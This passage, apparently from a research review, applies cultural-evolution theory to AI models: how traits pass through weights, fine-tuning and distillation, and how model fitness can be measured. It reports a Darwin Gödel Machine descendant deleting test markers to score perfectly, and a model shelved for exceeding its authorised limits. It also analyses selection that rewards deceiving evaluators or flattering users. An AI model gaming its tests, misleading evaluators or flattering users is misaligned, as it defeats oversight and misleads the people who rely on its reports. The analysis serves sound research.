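| Weight file | Every number in the model | Not from copying | People and servers, and AI agents in some tests |
| Fine-tuned descendant | The parent's weights, partly changed | Further training on new data | Developers |
| Model trained on another's output | Some of the other model's behaviour and knowledge | Gaps in the output, chance in training | Developers |
| Prompt or persona | A text, or a way of behaving | Editing by people, rewriting by models | Users, developers and models |
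| Design idea | A method or a structure | Deliberate redesign | Researchers and engineers |

### Exact copies

A weight file is the easiest of these units to identify, because a computer copies every number in it exactly. *ZipLLM* (2025) describes a system that saves storage space on Hugging Face, where developers share models. The system computes a short fingerprint of each file and treats files with matching fingerprints as duplicates. It finds many, because developers re-upload existing models or use the same components. Anyone can repeat the count without deciding what a model knows or believes.

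Memeticists struggled to show that people copy ideas accurately enough for selection. Weight files have the opposite problem, because copying them perfectly creates no new variants. Suppose 60 servers run model A and 40 run model B. If the operators prefer B, it can spread to all 100 servers by selection. But the process then stops, and further copying won't produce anything better than B. New variants have to come from somewhere else, usually more training.

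A copying program could also change a few weights at random. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026), a single-author manuscript, tested this in models with about 11,000 weights, far too small to hold a conversation. Each model had to make a working copy of itself. It also carried rules for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones, and models with better rules had more offspring. Hintze followed 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the start, the rules handled 50% of the blocks correctly. They improved to between 57% and 60% on average, then stopped improving.

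At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because random changes broke the copying program faster than selection could remove the damage. In twelve others, a chance change disabled the step that altered the weights, so models with this change copied themselves exactly. These models took over because none of their offspring were broken, and their populations could no longer adapt. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies left no offspring, and all of them died out.

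In organisms, genetic drift and the resources that accurate copying takes keep the mutation rate above zero. Computers can copy perfectly with almost no extra computation, so selection for reliable copying can remove the variation that further selection needs. This may not be true of every design. In Hintze's system, the same random changes affected both the copying program and the rules of the game, and Hintze leaves open whether protecting the copying program would help.

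### Copies with errors

In Hintze's main experiments, models inherited a text instead of weights. Each model produced a text that specified how to build and train the next model, and any mistakes it made in doing so were the mutations. In one model's text, "ever" had become "evs." in a passage that had no function. All 20 of that model's offspring inherited the misspelling, as did all 20 offspring of one of them.

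Hintze then let a population of 100 models compete, each with the same computing budget. A model left more working descendants if it copied its text accurately or needed less computing to train. The experiment deliberately started with a poor copier, and only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. By the inequality for lossy copying, a text would have needed about 18 times as many copies as its rivals to keep its share at the start, but only about 9% more by the end.

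All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations. The original model made 2 exact copies out of 24, the first carrier of one mutation made 12 out of 21, and the first carrier of both made 21 out of 25. Few studies of culture can identify a variant, its line of descent and its advantage so clearly. But this was one run, and the original model's poor copying left plenty of room for improvement. An earlier version copied itself exactly about 70% of the time, and all the mutations in its offspring were fatal. An AI model wrote the code and ran the experiments, and Hintze reviewed the work. The full code will become public only once a journal accepts the paper, so other researchers cannot yet rerun the experiments exactly.

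In an earlier run, Hintze mistook replication speed for fitness and selected parents by how fast they replicated, whether or not their offspring worked. One mutant was very fast because it skipped nearly all of its training. In generation 17 it was chosen as the parent 99 times out of 100, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also followed single lineages that carried extra content. One carried the rules of the block-catching game, and selection for high scores made these rules perfect in 107 steps. Another carried 100 facts, which had no effect on selection. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines of text stating the facts had changed, and the model could answer 84 of the 100 questions.

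A third line carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 and lost its title. Hintze counts this as drift too, but the story is a weaker example than the facts because selection may have favoured the cuts. Shorter texts take fewer resources to copy, and fitness in this line depended partly on resource use.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Developers who want a model for a particular purpose often fine-tune an existing one, training it further on a smaller dataset. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), models made by supervised fine-tuning account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, and models that received further general training account for 16%. Quantized models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory, account for another 4%.

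Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees from records of 1.86 million models on the platform, using labels in which developers name the model they started from. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and has 147 members over five generations. Only two of the original model's 18 direct descendants had descendants of their own. The deepest lineages on the platform have nearly 40 generations.

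Laufer and colleagues measured how similar models were by comparing their descriptions rather than their weights. The descriptions list details such as the licence, languages, task and software. The team counted the terms in each description, made rare terms count for more, and calculated how closely the results matched. Members of the same family were more alike than models picked at random. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more like each other than like the parent.

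Random mutation would instead make siblings differ more from each other than from their parent. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of its two offspring changes ten of them at random. Each offspring then differs from the parent in ten traits, but they differ from each other in about 19, because their changes rarely coincide. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way.

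In the records, the licence differed between parent and offspring in 15% of cases and the task in 23%, and most changes went in a consistent direction. Licences moved from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones, sometimes apparently in breach of the original terms. Descendants of models that supported many languages listed only a few, most often English. The documentation of a fine-tuned model was about half as long as its parent's.

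Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. Such pressures may explain why developers make the changes, but the trends are not evidence of selection among models, because they come from comparing parents with their own offspring. They therefore belong to the transmission term of the Price equation. If every model had exactly one descendant and each developer loosened the licence a little, the same trend would appear without any selection. To show selection, researchers would need to find that models with permissive licences have more descendants than others.

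The descriptions are also an indirect measure of what a model inherits, because developers can change a model's weights and its description, including the licence, independently of each other. About 30% of derived models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, so siblings may look alike partly because their developers used the same tools.

The family trees also omit any descent that developers did not declare, though comparing weights could fill some of these gaps. When a label is missing, the system in *ZipLLM* searches for the original model whose weights are closest to the new model's, much as the Facebook researchers traced a post to the most similar earlier text. A better study of inheritance would establish descent from weights and measure traits by testing how the models behave.

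Some models do not fit a tree because developers made them by merging the weights of two or more parent models. Laufer and colleagues left merged models out of the similarity analysis. Merging makes ancestry harder to trace, but it does not prevent selection, which also acts on organisms that reproduce sexually and so have two parents.

### Traits that pass through training data

In distillation, developers train a new model, the student, on the output of an existing one, the teacher. They don't copy the teacher's weights, so the student can inherit traits only through that output.

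In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that students can acquire traits that this output never mentions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment, which works as follows:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
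3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers cats, a student model sometimes names cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a mathematical argument. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, under certain conditions, training on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The student may then acquire the preference for cats along with the pattern of numbers.

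A student model that learns to prefer cats from numbers generated by a cat-preferring teacher meets Sperber's condition that a likeness must come from information in the source. A student could also prefer cats because it already tended to, but researchers can rule this out by training control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. A preference for an animal passed on best when the add-on was of intermediate size, and the best size varied by animal. When they trained all the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

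Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. A model called Qwen originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. In one test, after it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the same system prompt as in training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, although the weights were the same. A behavioural trait can therefore depend on the prompt as well as the weights, so a researcher has to specify both.

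Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree that the effect depends on LoRA. They found it in Pythia, a small research model, even when they trained all the weights. They also tested how much a teacher and student need to have in common by measuring, for each pair, how much more likely the student was than a control student to name the teacher's favourite animal.

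| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

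The results contradict the idea that teacher and student must start with the same weights for inheritance to occur. Even in the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control, when chance would rarely have produced more than 586. But inheritance was much weaker between different models. The last column also leaves out the students that failed to beat every control, so the typical gain across all students was probably smaller than the column shows.

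Tang and colleagues got a different result when the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. Teachers did not consistently pass traits to copies of themselves more effectively than to other models, and preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Developers increasingly use this kind of training, so it may be a more important route for unintended traits than lists of numbers.

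How accurately distillation passes on a trait depends on the particular teacher and student, so no single figure describes it. Swapping their roles could greatly change how much was passed on. The strength of the trait in the teacher also does not fully predict how much the student inherits. Two teachers with about equally strong preferences for an animal passed on different amounts, depending on whether the statements about the animal came at the start or the end of the documents they had been trained on.

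Researchers have not agreed on which feature of the numbers carries the trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that used each number about as often as the teacher had. These lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in the Pythia family of models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in a larger model. Researchers can still measure how much of the trait is passed on, because they chose it in advance and defined it as the probability of a particular answer.

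These experiments mostly concern models' preferences for particular animals. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with models of 160 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), which are tiny by current standards. Some of the largest effects they found between different models came after training so long that the students became worse at language.

A student model also has to acquire its teacher's knowledge. Hintze tested this by having a model of 0.6 billion parameters generate all the text used to train a new model from random weights. After about 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the student had recovered about a third of its teacher's margin over chance on standard tests. For example, if the teacher scored 55% on a test where guessing gives 25%, such a student would score about 35%.

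The student kept more of the facts that its teacher was surest of. It also learned to reproduce a short text almost perfectly long before it had learned much else, so fidelity varied widely within one copying. More training would help, but it is unclear by how much, because a curve that levels off at about 41% of the teacher's margin and a straight line fit the results equally well. Hintze trained only one full generation. If the next student also kept a third of its teacher's margin, it would have only a ninth of the original teacher's margin.

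*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tracks the language of such models over a longer span of ten generations. The average difference between its five separate runs fell by more than half, as they moved towards the same simple sentence order, regular word forms and a narrower range of constructions. Filtering the text for quality slowed the convergence. This convergence is a case of cultural attraction, because the features the final models share come from how such models learn.

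### Chains of language models

Models can also pass text to one another without being trained on it, as people do in a transmission chain. Acerbi and Stubbersfield tried this in 2023 with stories from earlier experiments on people. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, many human biases reappeared when language models summarised the material. People tend to preserve social information, negative information and details that fit stereotypes. The models had learned from human writing, so the results may reflect human biases as much as any property of the models themselves.

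Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps, starting from 20 human texts. They told the models to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then measured four properties, including length and toxicity, and fitted a line that predicts the final value of each property from its initial value:

final value = I + s × initial value

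If s is 1, differences between the original texts survive in full, and if s is 0, the chains all end at about the same value, I, wherever they began. Perez and colleagues used this line to estimate the strength of attraction, but its slope, s, also measures heredity in Lewontin's sense, since it describes how closely the last text resembles the first. They found stronger attraction when the instructions were more open-ended, and for toxicity than for length.

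A slope near zero can arise even when each copy is fairly accurate. If every step preserves 90% of a text's distance from the attractor, only about 0.5% remains after 50 steps. Selection could still act on such a text if it worked fast enough, but a small advantage would have little time to build up.

Newer studies have extended the method. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) repeatedly translates documents through several languages and back, and concludes that this distorts information. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that texts under repeated paraphrasing or translation either keep diverging or fall into cycles. In a cycle, the same few versions recur, so a text can persist even though most copies differ from their source.

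In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a news article about a plan to renovate libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it, such as names, dates, survey results and expressions of doubt. Each model in a chain of 100 received the previous model's message and had to pass on the important parts. On average, 8.8 of the 26 pieces survived all 100 steps. Names and other main elements of the story lasted much better than the evidence and the doubts.

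The number of surviving pieces fell from 26 to about nine over the first 20 steps, then stayed close to nine. If every piece had faced the same risk at each step, about 5% would have been lost per step, and almost nothing would remain after 100. The levelling off implies that some pieces are lost easily and others almost never. An average loss rate would therefore be misleading, and researchers need a separate rate for each kind of content.

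Ghafouri and Ferrara also found that texts with different degrees of certainty and emotion converged on a moderate, analytical style. Human readers found the final versions more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

Some of the losses may come from the instructions. A model told to share only the important parts is following them when it omits a survey result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, that an instruction to be accurate could hide a model's own tendencies. Its version of the experiment removes all such instructions and asks each model only to relay the message. To measure fidelity properly, researchers would have to run the same texts through the same model with several different instructions.

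### Prompts, personas and design ideas

A prompt is text, so researchers can count exact copies of it the way the Facebook team counted copies of status updates. Users who paste a prompt unchanged copy it perfectly, but if they ask a model to improve it first, the copying is more like a step in a transmission chain.

An exact copy of a prompt may affect different models differently, and a tiny change to a prompt can have a large effect. When Nief and colleagues replaced the name "Qwen" with "Claude" in the system prompt for both training and testing, the highest rate of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 50.4% to 75.8%. Atran found a similar difficulty with proverbs.

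Personas are much harder to count. Suppose a new chatbot declares its love for a user and then threatens him. One researcher might count this as a copy of Sydney because of the threats, while another might also require the name. Defining the persona as only what the two chatbots had in common would automatically make the copy perfect, as Dawkins's definition did for different versions of Darwin's theory. Researchers could avoid this by writing test questions and deciding which answers would count as the persona before they look at any new chatbots. They would still need to establish where the chatbot had learned the persona.

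Design ideas have the same two problems. An idea such as "train the model to reason step by step" has no clear boundary, and engineers can combine it with others or change it as they adopt it. Some parts of a design are easy to record, however, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that future studies could extract details of a model's structure from its configuration file.

Similar designs do not prove descent either. Hintze asked a range of AI models to write the starting text for a self-replicating language model. Five leading commercial models and two smaller, openly available ones succeeded. All seven texts had the same four main parts, although the models had not seen one another's answers. The similarities probably came from the request, which specified the general type of network, and from technical writing that all the models were trained on.

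Weight files, fine-tuned models and the exact text of prompts are defined well enough to count. Models trained on another model's output are just as easy to count, but outside the laboratory it may be hard to establish which model they descend from, because the student's weights need not resemble the teacher's. Personas and design ideas are as vague as the meme unless researchers settle beforehand on a test for identifying them.

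The choice of unit matters for Hendrycks's argument, which depends on traits such as a talent for deception building up over many generations. Copying a weight file would preserve that talent exactly but could not increase it. Fine-tuning could strengthen or remove it in a single generation, depending on what the developer trains for. If a competitor trained a new model on the deceptive model's output, the new model might inherit much of the talent or almost none. To argue that deception will accumulate, Hendrycks would have to specify how it passes from one system to the next and how much is lost each time.

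## How the fitness of AI systems can be measured

Even a trait that passes intact from one AI system to the next spreads by selection only if systems with it leave more copies or successors than systems without it. Hendrycks did not settle which copies or successors to count. There are at least five options, which suit different units.

| Measure | Unit it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running | Weight file | One copy may serve one person or thousands |
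| Computing power allocated | Program and its line of successors | Large models need more of it for the same work |
| Downloads | Published weight file | Software downloads some models that nobody uses |
| Paid use | Product, including its prompt and price | Depends on discounts and default settings |
| Derived models | Lineage | Many derived models have no users |

### Rankings that disagree

Because models differ in size, ranking them by downloads can give the opposite order from ranking them by the computing power they use. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), by May 2026 users had downloaded Alibaba's small model Qwen3-0.6B 108 million times and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 24.8 million times. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion for each token, and the computing power needed per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of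 parameters used. If every download led to the same amount of text, DeepSeek-R1 would use about 14 times as much computing power as Qwen3-0.6B, with less than a quarter of the downloads.

Whole families of models also rank differently depending on the measure. Meta's Llama ranks above DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi by downloads, but below both by use. Llama had 476 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Alibaba's Qwen with 942 million, and developers still based 11% of new derived models on it. But on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies, Llama's share of the tokens processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31.1% of those tokens, with 128 million downloads to date. Xiaomi had 27.2%, a month after releasing its model and without a matching number of downloads.

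The data exaggerate part of this contrast because OpenRouter supplied figures for only the ten most-used open models each month. A zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten. *Economies of Open Intelligence* treats all of OpenRouter's figures as unreliable, because they come from a limited sample of users and models and favour models that people cannot easily get elsewhere. Lambert and Brand reply, in effect, that all the measures show the same broad trends, such as the shift from American to Chinese models in 2025. But measures that show the same broad trend can still give different results for particular models, and a claim that selection favours some trait depends on which models did well.

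Download counts are also an imperfect measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's file. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, automatically downloads the small model OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Conversely, a company can download a model once and run it on thousands of servers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* therefore counts at most one download per user per day, and for some purposes only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

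Whether automatic downloads should count toward fitness depends on the claim. Blackmore's argument is about information that machines copy, so a file that software keeps fetching for no human purpose would be a success. If the claim is about which behaviour reaches users, these downloads should be left out because they don't measure that.

Measuring fitness by downloads also requires deciding whether a download of an adapted model counts for the adapter or for the original developer. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the largest share of downloads (16.4%) went to lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. *Economies of Open Intelligence* sometimes credits such downloads to the original model instead. The choice is similar to counting either an animal's offspring or all its descendants.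 A model that few people use directly can still rank high if downloads of its adaptations are included.

Counts of derived models come closest to what biologists mean by reproduction. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, used them to compare models with their own parents. For each of 29,286 models that had both a parent and derivatives, they looked at what developers built in the following 90 days and calculated

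(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

where X is the number of new models derived from the model alone, Z the number derived from its parent alone, and Y the number derived from both. The average was −0.53, so developers mostly went on building on the parent.

This index depends heavily on how popular the parent is. A model with 20 derivatives scores −0.96 if its parent gained 1,000 in the same period, but +0.33 if its parent gained 10. A low score may therefore mean only that the model's parent is popular.

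Measured fitness also depends on how long the models are observed. Lambert and Brand compare each new model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age, so that older models don't have a head start. A week after release, MiniMax M2.1 had 4.16 times as many downloads as its comparison model, and Kimi K2.5 had 1.64 times as many. After 90 days, the ratio was 0.78 for MiniMax M2.1 and 9.55 for Kimi K2.5.

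### Fitness read off from success

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, give every model a number that they call its relative fitness. They borrowed the method from research on scientific citations and fitted this curve to the number of fine-tuned versions, c, that a model has t months after its release:

c = e^(λΦ) − 1

Here λ is the relative fitness, and Φ rises from 0 to 1 over time at a pace set by two other fitted numbers. Once Φ reaches 1, the number of fine-tuned versions is e^λ − 1, so a fitness of 5 means about 147 versions and a fitness of 10 means about 22,000.

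Fitness in this sense is the eventual number of descendants expressed on a different scale. It may be useful for forecasting, but as an explanation it is as circular as Dawkins's measures of a tune or a shoe. Some of the fitted values also cannot be taken literally. A few exceed 100,000, which would imply more fine-tuned versions than there are atoms in the universe.

Forecasts from early data can also be badly wrong. Using 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues expected DeepSeek-R1 to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. Lambert and Brand's count for May 2026, more than a year later, is about a fiftieth of that.

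### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, two AI models share a market, and researchers score how often each one flatters its users. Over a year, use of model A falls by 10% and use of model B grows by 50%. Their developers then retrain both models, which lowers each score by 0.1.

| | Model A | Model B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use at the start | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Flattery score at the start | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 on average |
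| Use multiplies by | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.08 on average |
| Share of use a year later | 58.3% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Flattery score after retraining | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.27 on average |

The Price equation separates the two causes. The shift towards model B alone would have raised the average score from 0.32 to about 0.367, so the selection term is about +0.047. Retraining contributes −0.1, so the average falls to about 0.267. Selection in the market favoured the more flattering model, but an observer who saw only the two averages might conclude that it had worked against flattery. The average would start to rise if the developers stopped retraining.

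The result also depends on the measure of fitness, and two measures can give opposite results that are both correct. Suppose A and B are also the ancestors of 70% and 30% of the derived models, and that over the same year A's descendants multiply by 1.2 and B's by 0.8. The selection term is then about −0.031, so selection disfavours flattery among developers even though it favours flattery among users.

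A positive selection term does not show that users wanted flattery. With only two models, every difference between them explains the result equally well. Model B might have grown because it was cheaper, or because a phone company made it the default. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of the same model that differ only in how much they flatter, and recording how many people keep using each. That would measure the advantage of flattery separately from its spread, as transmission-chain experiments do for gossip.

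### Harris's self-designing programs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris imagines programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each program's successors receive. He uses that amount as the measure of the program's fitness. People therefore control a program's fitness but not the successors it proposes.

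Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, so biologists can picture evolution as movement across a landscape. Harris replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree, in which each program has some probability of producing each possible successor. Successors may have little in common with the program that produced them, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier program.

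Fitness can fall in such a process, although a well-known theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher might suggest that it must rise. Harris derives the theorem by using fitness itself as the trait in the Price equation. Without mutation, average fitness changes by its variance divided by its mean, which can never be negative. But redesign adds a second term, which can be large and negative. In the simplest counterexample, every program has exactly one possible successor, which is slightly less fit. Fitness then falls for ever, because there are no alternatives to select from.

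Immediate fitness therefore poorly predicts which programs will have descendants in the long run. Harris's alternative is the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows in each generation. If the line starts with one unit of computing power and holds Z(s) units after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. After one generation, A's line has 2 units and B's has 1. After three generations, A's line still has 2 units but B's has 2.25, and B's lead keeps growing. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Measuring success for only one generation would wrongly rank A above B.

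A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's line includes everything its descendants produce. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which the original program has a fitness of 1. Its two possible successors have fitnesses of 0.5 and 1.5, and later steps go up or down by a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. The fitness of a line that always goes up approaches 2. A line that goes down at the first step cannot get above 1, however well its later programs are designed, so its share of the population shrinks toward zero.

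Harris then asks what would make fitness rise reliably. One possibility is that every program has at least a fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, for instance by proposing a copy. This guarantees only a lower bound on long-run growth. If the chance is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the long-run average growth factor is at least 0.2, which still allows a steep decline.

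A stronger condition does produce convergence: every program must have some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only further locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable program. Without an upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs can keep reappearing.

The proof treats the population as infinitely divisible, so unlocked programs keep finding better designs however small their share becomes. Real populations are finite, so locked copies could crowd out the last program capable of redesign long before it found the best design, much as exact copiers took over some of Hintze's populations and ended their adaptation. The tree also rules out merging, although Wei and colleagues counted 14,455 merged models on Hugging Face. Harris acknowledges this limitation,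 and also that the programs in the theory cannot communicate or respond to what people do.

### When deception pays

Harris's result on deception bears on Hendrycks's argument. Suppose the computing power a program receives is the sum of two parts, one for real ability and one for misleading its evaluators, and successors inherit the two independently. If locked copies are possible and fitness has a limit, evolution maximises both parts, because the total is highest only when each part is at its highest.

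For example, suppose a program can earn up to 10 units for ability and up to 3 for deception. The most capable honest program gets 10 and its deceptive rival gets 13. If both copy themselves exactly, the ratio of honest to deceptive programs falls to about 7% of its starting value after ten generations. Harris needs to assume only that evaluators reward deception by mistake, while Hendrycks needs to assume that selection favours selfishness in general.

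Under the same mathematics, selection would favour honesty if evaluators caught deceptive programs often enough to cut their resources on average. The theory therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Boudry and his critics over whether retraining puts deception at a disadvantage. By the theory's account, they would need to measure how much more or less computing power a system's successors receive because the system deceives.

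Harris suggests using automatic tests instead of human judgement to allocate resources, which would remove the reward for fooling people. Harris accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. One descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the test used to detect made-up results.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of the quantities in this theory for real AI systems. These quantities include how much computing power each model's successors receive, how likely a system is to propose a better or worse successor, how often it would preserve itself unchanged, and how high fitness can go. Harris proves what follows from assumptions about these quantities but does not estimate any of them.

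### Selection that corrects the evaluator

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define fitness differently, as success in an environment that nobody in the model controls. Each individual chooses one of two actions. In each generation only one action works, the same one for everybody, and only those who chose it reproduce. If action *a* works with probability *p*, a population does best in the long run when a share *p* of its members choose it. If everyone always chose *a*, the population would die out the first time the other action worked.

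When a share f choose a instead, the population's expected logarithmic growth falls short of the best possible by

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

in each generation. Lo and Zhao suppose that p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. Individuals who still behave as if it were 0.4 lose 0.081, so a lineage with the right behaviour gains on them by about 8% a generation. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 belongs to that lineage. Lo and Zhao simulated how long the population takes to eliminate 99% of its shortfall in three cases:

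- Darwinian evolution: behaviour is fixed, and the well-adapted lineage has to spread by leaving more offspring. This takes about 145 generations.
- Lamarckian evolution: the other lineage also learns, closing a tenth of its remaining distance from the best behaviour in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement. This takes 22 generations.
- Agent-directed evolution: before learning, agents also try out variants of their behaviour and keep the one that an evaluator rates best. This takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 4.1 with five.

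Learning is not always faster than selection. If learning closes only a hundredth of the distance in each generation, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations.

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator the wrong target. The agents approach it as quickly as they approached the correct one, and their scores keep improving. Trying more variants only gets them to the wrong target sooner. Selection can still correct the population, because the well-adapted lineage leaves more offspring, but it does so slowly when the error is small. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.6, the well-adapted lineage gains only about 0.5% a generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it would need roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

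Harris's population has no such remedy, because the evaluators' decisions are the fitness function. Any mistake they make becomes part of what evolution maximises. Lo and Zhao separate the evaluator, who guides learning and search, from reproduction, which depends on what actually works. They can do so partly because their assumptions are generous: some individuals already have the right behaviour and keep it, there are only two lineages and no mutations, and every variant moves towards the evaluator's target. Harris assumes no direction at all, which is why fitness can fall.

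AI companies combine the two arrangements. A company's evaluators decide which model to release, and customers then decide whether to use it. If a model performs well in tests but fails at its job, customers may correct the error by not using it. But the "right" behaviour in Lo and Zhao's model is whatever reproduces fastest, which need not be good for people. If a model's harm falls on outsiders, or if customers enjoy being misled, customers' choices will not correct the problem.

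### Who does the selecting

OpenAI's handling of an older model, GPT-4o, shows why it is hard to say whose preferences these measures record. The company removed GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After many users protested, OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers, but it later retired it.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o prolonged its use, which partly supports Hendrycks's expectation that systems people find hard to give up will outlast others. But users could only put pressure on OpenAI, because they did not have the weights to run the model themselves, and the company's decision prevailed. If OpenAI had published the weights, the same users could have kept running the model for as long as they liked.

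The episode also shows that survival differs from reproduction. Bringing GPT-4o back increased the number of copies running but did not necessarily give it any successors. If OpenAI had instead retired it at once and trained later models to imitate what its admirers liked, the model would have disappeared while those traits spread. Measured by paid use, GPT-4o would succeed in the first case and fail in the second, although the second could influence later systems more.

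Selection acted on GPT-6.1 Astra before the public had any choice. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Boudry and Friederich compare this kind of selection to dog breeding.

The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra has a fitness of zero if fitness is measured by paid use. Its fitness measured by derived models is unknown, because OpenAI could still use the weights, the training methods or the model's output to build a successor. A researcher who studied only released models would miss this case and so underestimate how strongly developers select against such behaviour. Memeticists who looked only at ideas that had spread had the same problem.

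### A neutral baseline for model adoption

A neutral model of adoption would work like the one for baby names. Each developer who needs a base model would copy the choice of a random recent developer or, with small probability μ, try a base model that nobody had used before.

As with names, extreme inequality is weak evidence of selection. Bhandari and colleagues found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.26%, accounted for 80% of fine-tuned versions. Wei and colleagues report that the number of models with k derivatives falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^1.92. Random copying also produces such a pattern, with an exponent of 1 + 1/(1 − μ), where μ is the number of different parent models divided by the number of derivations. Wei and colleagues' network has about 90,700 different parents and 682,785 derivations, so μ is about 0.13 and the predicted exponent is about 2.15. With that exponent,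 models with twice as many derivatives would be 4.4 times rarer, compared with 3.8 times in the data.

The real distribution is somewhat more unequal than this rough calculation predicts. Selection could explain the difference, but so could a change in μ over the years, or developers who upload hundreds of models at once.

Changes over time would provide a better test. Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Under neutral copying, a variant's chance of taking over completely equals its current share, a standard result that *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies to the words in machine-written text. A family with a 1% share therefore has at most a 1 in 69 chance of ever reaching 69%. These odds don't rule out luck, because Qwen attracts attention only because it became dominant. If dozens of families had each started with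 a 1% share, one of them might well have become dominant by chance.

The speed of the rise is more informative. Qwen gained nearly three percentage points a month on average. By the formula used for baby names, chance would typically move a share near 50% by far less than that if developers made 10,000 independent choices a month, but by more if they made only 100. The number of independent choices matters more than the number of models, and it could be small if most developers follow the same few tutorials or default settings. Lambert and Brand attribute one odd month in the data, June 2024, mostly to spam.

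Even convincingly rejecting drift would leave several explanations for Qwen's lead. One could be the number of models Alibaba releases, which includes 66 in the Qwen3 family alone. If developers picked at random from everything available, a company that released more models would gain a larger share even if its models were no better. A second baseline, in which every new release has the same chance of attracting developers, would show how much of Qwen's lead comes from the number of its models.

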